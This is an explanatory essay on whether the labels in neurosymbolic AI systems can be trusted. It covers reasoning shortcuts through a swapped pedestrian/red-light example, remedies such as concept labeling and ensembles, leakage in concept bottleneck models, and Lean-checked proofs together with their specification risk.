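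Some hybrids meet these conditions much better than others. A hospital pharmacy could maintain a few hundred limits on doses and drug combinations, record the reason for each, and test them all whenever one changed. This would be a sound use of explicit knowledge even if the language model proposing the prescriptions remained unreadable. If a hybrid relied on a million machine-written statements about medicine, its knowledge would be explicit, but its overseers would have read only a small part of it.

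## Do the labels keep their meaning when a neural network supplies the facts?

A program's labels mean something to the people who read them, but the program would run the same way if the labels were changed. Drew McDermott (not the John McDermott who built R1) warned in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) that AI researchers were forgetting this. In a passage reprinted in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he objected to names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL for parts of a program. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince someone that it carries out some part of understanding.

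If someone had renamed every term in MYCIN's rules in this way, the inference engine would have reached the same conclusions, but no doctor could have answered its questions. The English words connected the rules to the patient. The specialist who wrote a rule about contaminants and the doctor who answered a question about them had similar training and meant much the same thing by "contaminant".

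In many hybrids, a neural network supplies the facts in place of the doctor. Developers often train it only on correct final decisions, because labeling every fact in every example is expensive. The name of a fact, such as "pedestrian", has no effect on this training, so developers could call it G0034 and get the same network.

### Rules weighted by a network's beliefs

De Smet and De Raedt (2025), in *Defining Neurosymbolic AI*, give a general formula for how such hybrids reason, and list 26 existing systems that fit it:

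> F(φ) = ∫ l(φ, ω) b(φ, ω) dm(ω)

Here φ is a logical statement, and ω is one possible state of the facts. The logic function l selects which states to include, usually by giving 1 if φ is true in ω and 0 if it is false. The belief function b is the weight the network gives to ω. The integral adds up the products of l and b over all possible states, and m specifies how to count the states. If every fact is either true or false, the integral is an ordinary sum.

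Take a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Suppose the network examines a camera image and gives a 20% probability to a pedestrian and 90% to a red light, independently of each other. The rule requires the car to stop in three of the four possible states:

> 0.18 (both) + 0.02 (pedestrian only) + 0.72 (red light only) = 0.92

If the network had swapped its labels, giving 90% to a pedestrian and 20% to a red light, the two middle numbers would change places and the total would still be 0.92.

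The formula also allows different kinds of logic, and the choice can change what a readable rule means. De Smet and De Raedt use the rule that happiness requires coffee or a publication. In one version of fuzzy logic, the rule is fully satisfied if "has coffee" and "has a publication" are each true to degree 0.5. If they are instead independent events with 50% probability each, the chance that at least one is true is 75%. A reviewer therefore needs to know how the system calculates "or".

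De Smet and De Raedt's definition doesn't restrict how the network learns its beliefs, so a system can meet it even if the number it assigns to "red light" is unrelated to red lights.

### A network that swaps pedestrians and red lights

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use the same traffic rule to explain reasoning shortcuts. A hybrid has learned a reasoning shortcut if it gives right answers while its internal concepts mean something other than their labels. Suppose a network reports every pedestrian as a red light and every red light as a pedestrian:

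| On the road | Network's report | Right decision | Car's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | Stop |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop | Stop |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop |

The car makes the right decision every time, so training does not correct the network's labels. More data of the same kind would not help, because the table already covers every situation.

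Now suppose developers reuse the network in an ambulance. They add a rule that in an emergency the vehicle may ignore red lights but must still stop for pedestrians:

| On the road in an emergency | Network's report | Right decision | Ambulance's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop | **Go** |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Go | **Stop** |
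| Both | Both | Stop | Stop |

The ambulance drives at a pedestrian and waits at an empty crossing. Both rules are correct, so a specialist who reviewed them would find nothing to change.

The explanations are wrong too, even when the decision is right. If the original car stops for a pedestrian, its trace gives a red light as the reason. The trace is faithful, because the report of a red light did produce the decision, but it is wrong about what was on the road. Formal verification can fail in the same way. Engineers could validly prove that the ambulance always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but the proof would not show that it stops for real pedestrians.

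Marconato and colleagues point out that reasoning shortcuts are harmless if people only need the decisions to be correct under the original rules. But overseers also want to understand those decisions, and developers often reuse components that have worked well.

### How many wrong labelings fit the data

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defined a shortcut as a set of learned concepts that fits the training data as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. Training can therefore succeed and still produce the wrong concepts, because they score as well as the right ones. Researchers used to think that good rules would lead a network to good concepts and that faulty concepts were accidents of learning, which *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) describes as the consensus of the time.

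The traffic rule allows many such ties. The network has to output "neither" when the road is clear, or the car will stop for no reason. In each of the other three situations, it can output any of the three states that make the car stop. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible labelings, and 26 of them are wrong.

Training on emergencies as well would reduce the number to four, provided the network labels the road the same way whether or not there is an emergency. The network would have to report a lone red light correctly, because that is the only state in which the car normally stops but goes in an emergency. It could still confuse a lone pedestrian with a pedestrian at a red light, since both rules treat these alike. A third rule might expose this confusion, as the emergency rule exposed the swap.

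Such confusions are hard to find in a large set of rules. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete and that finding the smallest repair is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper also shows that checking only for pairs of labels that could be swapped can miss shortcuts, because a network may be able to rotate three or more labels even when no two can be swapped.

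Developers can use a tool called countrss to estimate the number of shortcuts before training. But some measures are less dependable. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) found that a published measure of interchangeable labels gave different results on the same benchmark, depending on how the benchmark was translated into the required form.

### Remedies and what they cost

Marconato and colleagues review ways to prevent shortcuts. In the traffic example, the main ones would work as follows:

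| Remedy | How it helps | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts | People mark pedestrians and red lights in the training images | Labeling is expensive, and the network may still be wrong about combinations nobody marked |
| Provide a few typical examples of each concept | The network compares new scenes with these examples | Examples of the same concept must look alike to the network |
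| Add a rule | If red and green lights cannot appear together, the network cannot call a pedestrian at a green light a red light | Someone has to find a suitable rule, and some tasks, such as addition, have no rules to add |
| Train on several tasks | Emergencies reveal the swap | Each task needs its own correct answers, and some shortcuts may survive |
| Reconstruct the image from the concepts | The network cannot merge two concepts without losing detail | Swaps remain possible, and street scenes are hard to reconstruct |
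| Process each object separately | The network cannot attribute one object's features to another | Something has to locate the objects first |

The methods that need extra labels are generally the most effective, and Marconato and colleagues consider finding a cheap and reliable alternative an open problem. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) put rules and constraints into a single matrix to reduce shortcuts, and found that such choices about how to connect the rules to the network are critical.

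If developers cannot remove the shortcuts, they can at least find out which labels are doubtful. A method called bears trains several networks to make correct decisions with different concepts. Suppose two of them examine a scene with a lone pedestrian, and one outputs "pedestrian" while the other outputs "red light". Averaging their outputs gives each concept a probability of 50%. If both networks agree about green lights, a user can see that the pedestrian and red-light labels are the doubtful ones, and developers can pay people to label only those concepts. Five to ten networks are usually enough, but training them takes more computation than training one.

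The program has to keep each network's complete output when averaging. If it treated the two 50% figures as independent, it would calculate a 25% probability that the road is clear, although both networks gave a 100% probability that the car should stop. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids this error by using a single network that can represent links between concepts.

Models trained on both images and text are another possible solution. Their training data pairs the word "pedestrian" with many pictures of pedestrians, so the name does affect what they learn. Marconato and colleagues expect this to prevent some shortcuts, but they cite studies from 2025 in which such models failed to identify basic visual concepts. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but developers would still have to test them on the concepts they plan to use.

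### Information that leaks through a concept

A label can also be correct and still carry information that its name does not cover. Concept bottleneck models, such as the one that judged emails by time pressure and five other concepts, often pass a decimal number for each concept to the stage that makes the prediction. The network can learn to encode other information in small differences in these numbers. Researchers call this leakage and were studying it by 2021.

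Suppose a model for choosing antibiotics gives "gram-negative" a value of 0.93 for patients from one hospital and 0.94 for patients from another. A doctor would read both as a confident yes, but the prediction stage could learn to treat them differently. The hospital would then affect the prescription without appearing in the list of concepts. Changing "gram-negative" to "no" would also erase the information about the hospital, so the doctor could not tell how much of the change in the prescription was due to the Gram stain result.

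Developers can round each concept's value to yes or no before passing it on. Rounding removes the information in the decimals, but it also discards real uncertainty and can make the model less accurate. It would not prevent the network from swapping pedestrians and red lights.

A concept bottleneck model usually also learns its prediction formula from data, so the formula may be wrong even if the concepts are right. In an example adapted from Marconato and colleagues, a model must predict whether the sum of two digits is odd. The training data contain pairs of even digits, pairs of odd digits, and pairs with an odd digit followed by an even one. If odd is 1 and even is 0, subtracting the second value from the first gives the right answer for all of these pairs. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1 instead of 1. Labeling the concepts might not correct this formula.

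### Facts from cameras and facts from files

A hybrid can get some of its facts from sources other than a neural network. *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (Wickramarachchi, Francis and Oltramari, 2026) describes a design at the engineering company Bosch for a robot that tightens screws. A vision-language model classifies the screw's thread as M3 from the camera image, with a confidence of 0.70. The hole's thread size and material come from design files, and the program treats both as certain.

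A planner then checks that the screw fits the hole and looks up the maximum torque for that thread and material, 0.6 newton-metres. The robot stops tightening if it reaches this limit. Because the program stores the source of each fact, a reviewer can see that the torque limit depends on the design files and that the conclusion that the screw fits depends partly on the camera. If the 0.70 confidence is calibrated, about three in ten such screws will not be M3. Wickramarachchi and colleagues propose that the planner hold back facts with low confidence, but they report no trial of the system.

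*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) goes further in limiting what neural networks may decide. In its system for engineering and space operations, learned models suggest actions, a program checks them against hard physical limits, and a validated method such as a physics simulation makes the final decision. On unfamiliar aircraft shapes, the system raised the share of airflow simulations that reached a stable solution from under 1% to 74%.

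This result shows that a hybrid can be useful, not that its labels are right. But many of the facts GURU checks are physical quantities, so an engineer who doubts a reported distance can measure it with a separate instrument. It is harder to check independently whether an email conveys "time pressure".

### Proofs that nobody has to read

Formal mathematical proofs avoid the problem of swapped labels, because each symbol means exactly what its definition states. Mathematicians can write such proofs in Lean, a programming language whose small central program, the kernel, checks each step. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* explains that the tools that generate a proof don't need to be free of errors, because the kernel will reject any invalid proof they produce.

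People can guard against errors in the kernel by also checking proofs with a second, independent one. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents an independent checker that could verify all of Lean's main mathematical library and ran only 20 to 50% slower than the original.

A neural network that writes proofs for Lean to check is therefore a hybrid in which a formal checker tests the network's output. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI used this approach to settle a question about the Fourier transform, which separates a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. The standard method needs about N log N operations for N samples. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that the minimum in the usual theoretical model is about N times the square root of log N.

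Within a day, a blogger known as Ikesan had rebuilt the formal proof on an Apple computer, which took about four hours. Lean accepted the proof and found no unfinished steps or added assumptions. When Ikesan changed the exponent in the statement from 1/2 to 1/3, the check failed, as it should have.

*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that two separately written kernels accepted OpenAI's related proof about matrix multiplication and the OpenAI files it relies on, 257,771 lines in all. At ten seconds a line, a person would need about 700 hours just to read them.

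### What people must still read

Lean's kernel checks that a proof supports a statement, but not that the statement is what anyone meant to prove. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this "specification risk". According to the Lean manual, a proof follows from the definitions and axioms in the file and its imports. If a file defined the cost of every algorithm as zero, Lean would accept a proof that every algorithm has zero cost.

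A tool called Comparator helps people keep control of the statement being proved. A person writes the statement in a trusted file, and an AI system supplies the proof separately. According to its page on Lean's package site, the tool guarantees that the proof establishes the same statement, that it uses only the permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. Lean's manual recommends this check for high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI", but warns that it is meaningful only if the trusted statement is correct.

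That statement is short for the Fourier result. A gate forms a weighted sum of two earlier values, and the transform's complexity is the smallest number of gates needed to compute it exactly. A reader who knows the mathematics can examine these definitions without reading the proof.

The definitions also show that the result changes little for engineers. They leave out moving data and using memory, which take up most of the time in real programs. With a million samples, the standard method's factor of log N is roughly 20 and the new factor is roughly 4.5, so the speedup is at most a factor of four or five, even before counting data movement and memory use. Someone who read only that the standard method is "not optimal" might expect much faster software.

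A reader also has to notice what the formal statement leaves out. OpenAI's matrix multiplication paper implies that any ordinary circuit needs more than a certain number of gates to test whether all the items in a list are different. OpenAI formally proved this only for a special kind of network and explained in prose how it extends to ordinary circuits. Go Check Yourself formally proves that extension. It also proves that circuits for this task exist, so the result is not true merely because there are no such circuits.

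This reading matters more when an AI system writes the statement as well as the proof. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared the papers with a model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. For results without such a translation, people have to judge the argument themselves. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes a warning from OpenAI that some of these results "could have issues".

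### Why "harm" has no such definition

The Fourier proof defines what counts as a gate, so that definition cannot be false. But "harm" refers to what happens to people, so any definition of it can leave something out.

Suppose a hospital defines a harmful dose as one that raises a drug's concentration above a toxic level. A program can check this limit, but it will allow a dose too low to save the patient's life. The hospital could also require a dose that is likely to cure the infection, but then it has to define "cure". Even the toxic limit depends on facts about the patient, such as body weight, which may come from a faulty record or a neural network.

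Scientist AI has the same difficulty with labels, because its designers describe harm in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues accept that a statement's intended meaning has to come from the wider pattern of evidence, not from its wording alone. Their design therefore depends on testing whether the network has learned that meaning.

### Which labels overseers can rely on

The evidence supports the sceptics' prediction that labels may mislead, at least when developers train a network only on final decisions. Hybrids do not have to work this way, and a label is much more reliable if people have marked examples of it, if the fact comes from a design file or an independent measurement, or if the symbol has a complete formal definition. The case for explicit structure is strongest in mathematics, and it is also good for limits on measurable quantities.

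Recorded reasons can help with the remaining labels. Developers could write down what "pedestrian" was meant to include, such as a person in a wheelchair or a child on a scooter, and which examples they used to test the label. A later team could then see whether the label was suitable for use in an ambulance.

The test has to compare the network's report with what a person sees in the image. One photograph of a pedestrian on a road without a traffic light would expose a complete swap of the "pedestrian" and "red light" labels. But if the network mistakes only 1% of pedestrians for red lights, developers would need about 300 photographs of different pedestrians to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.
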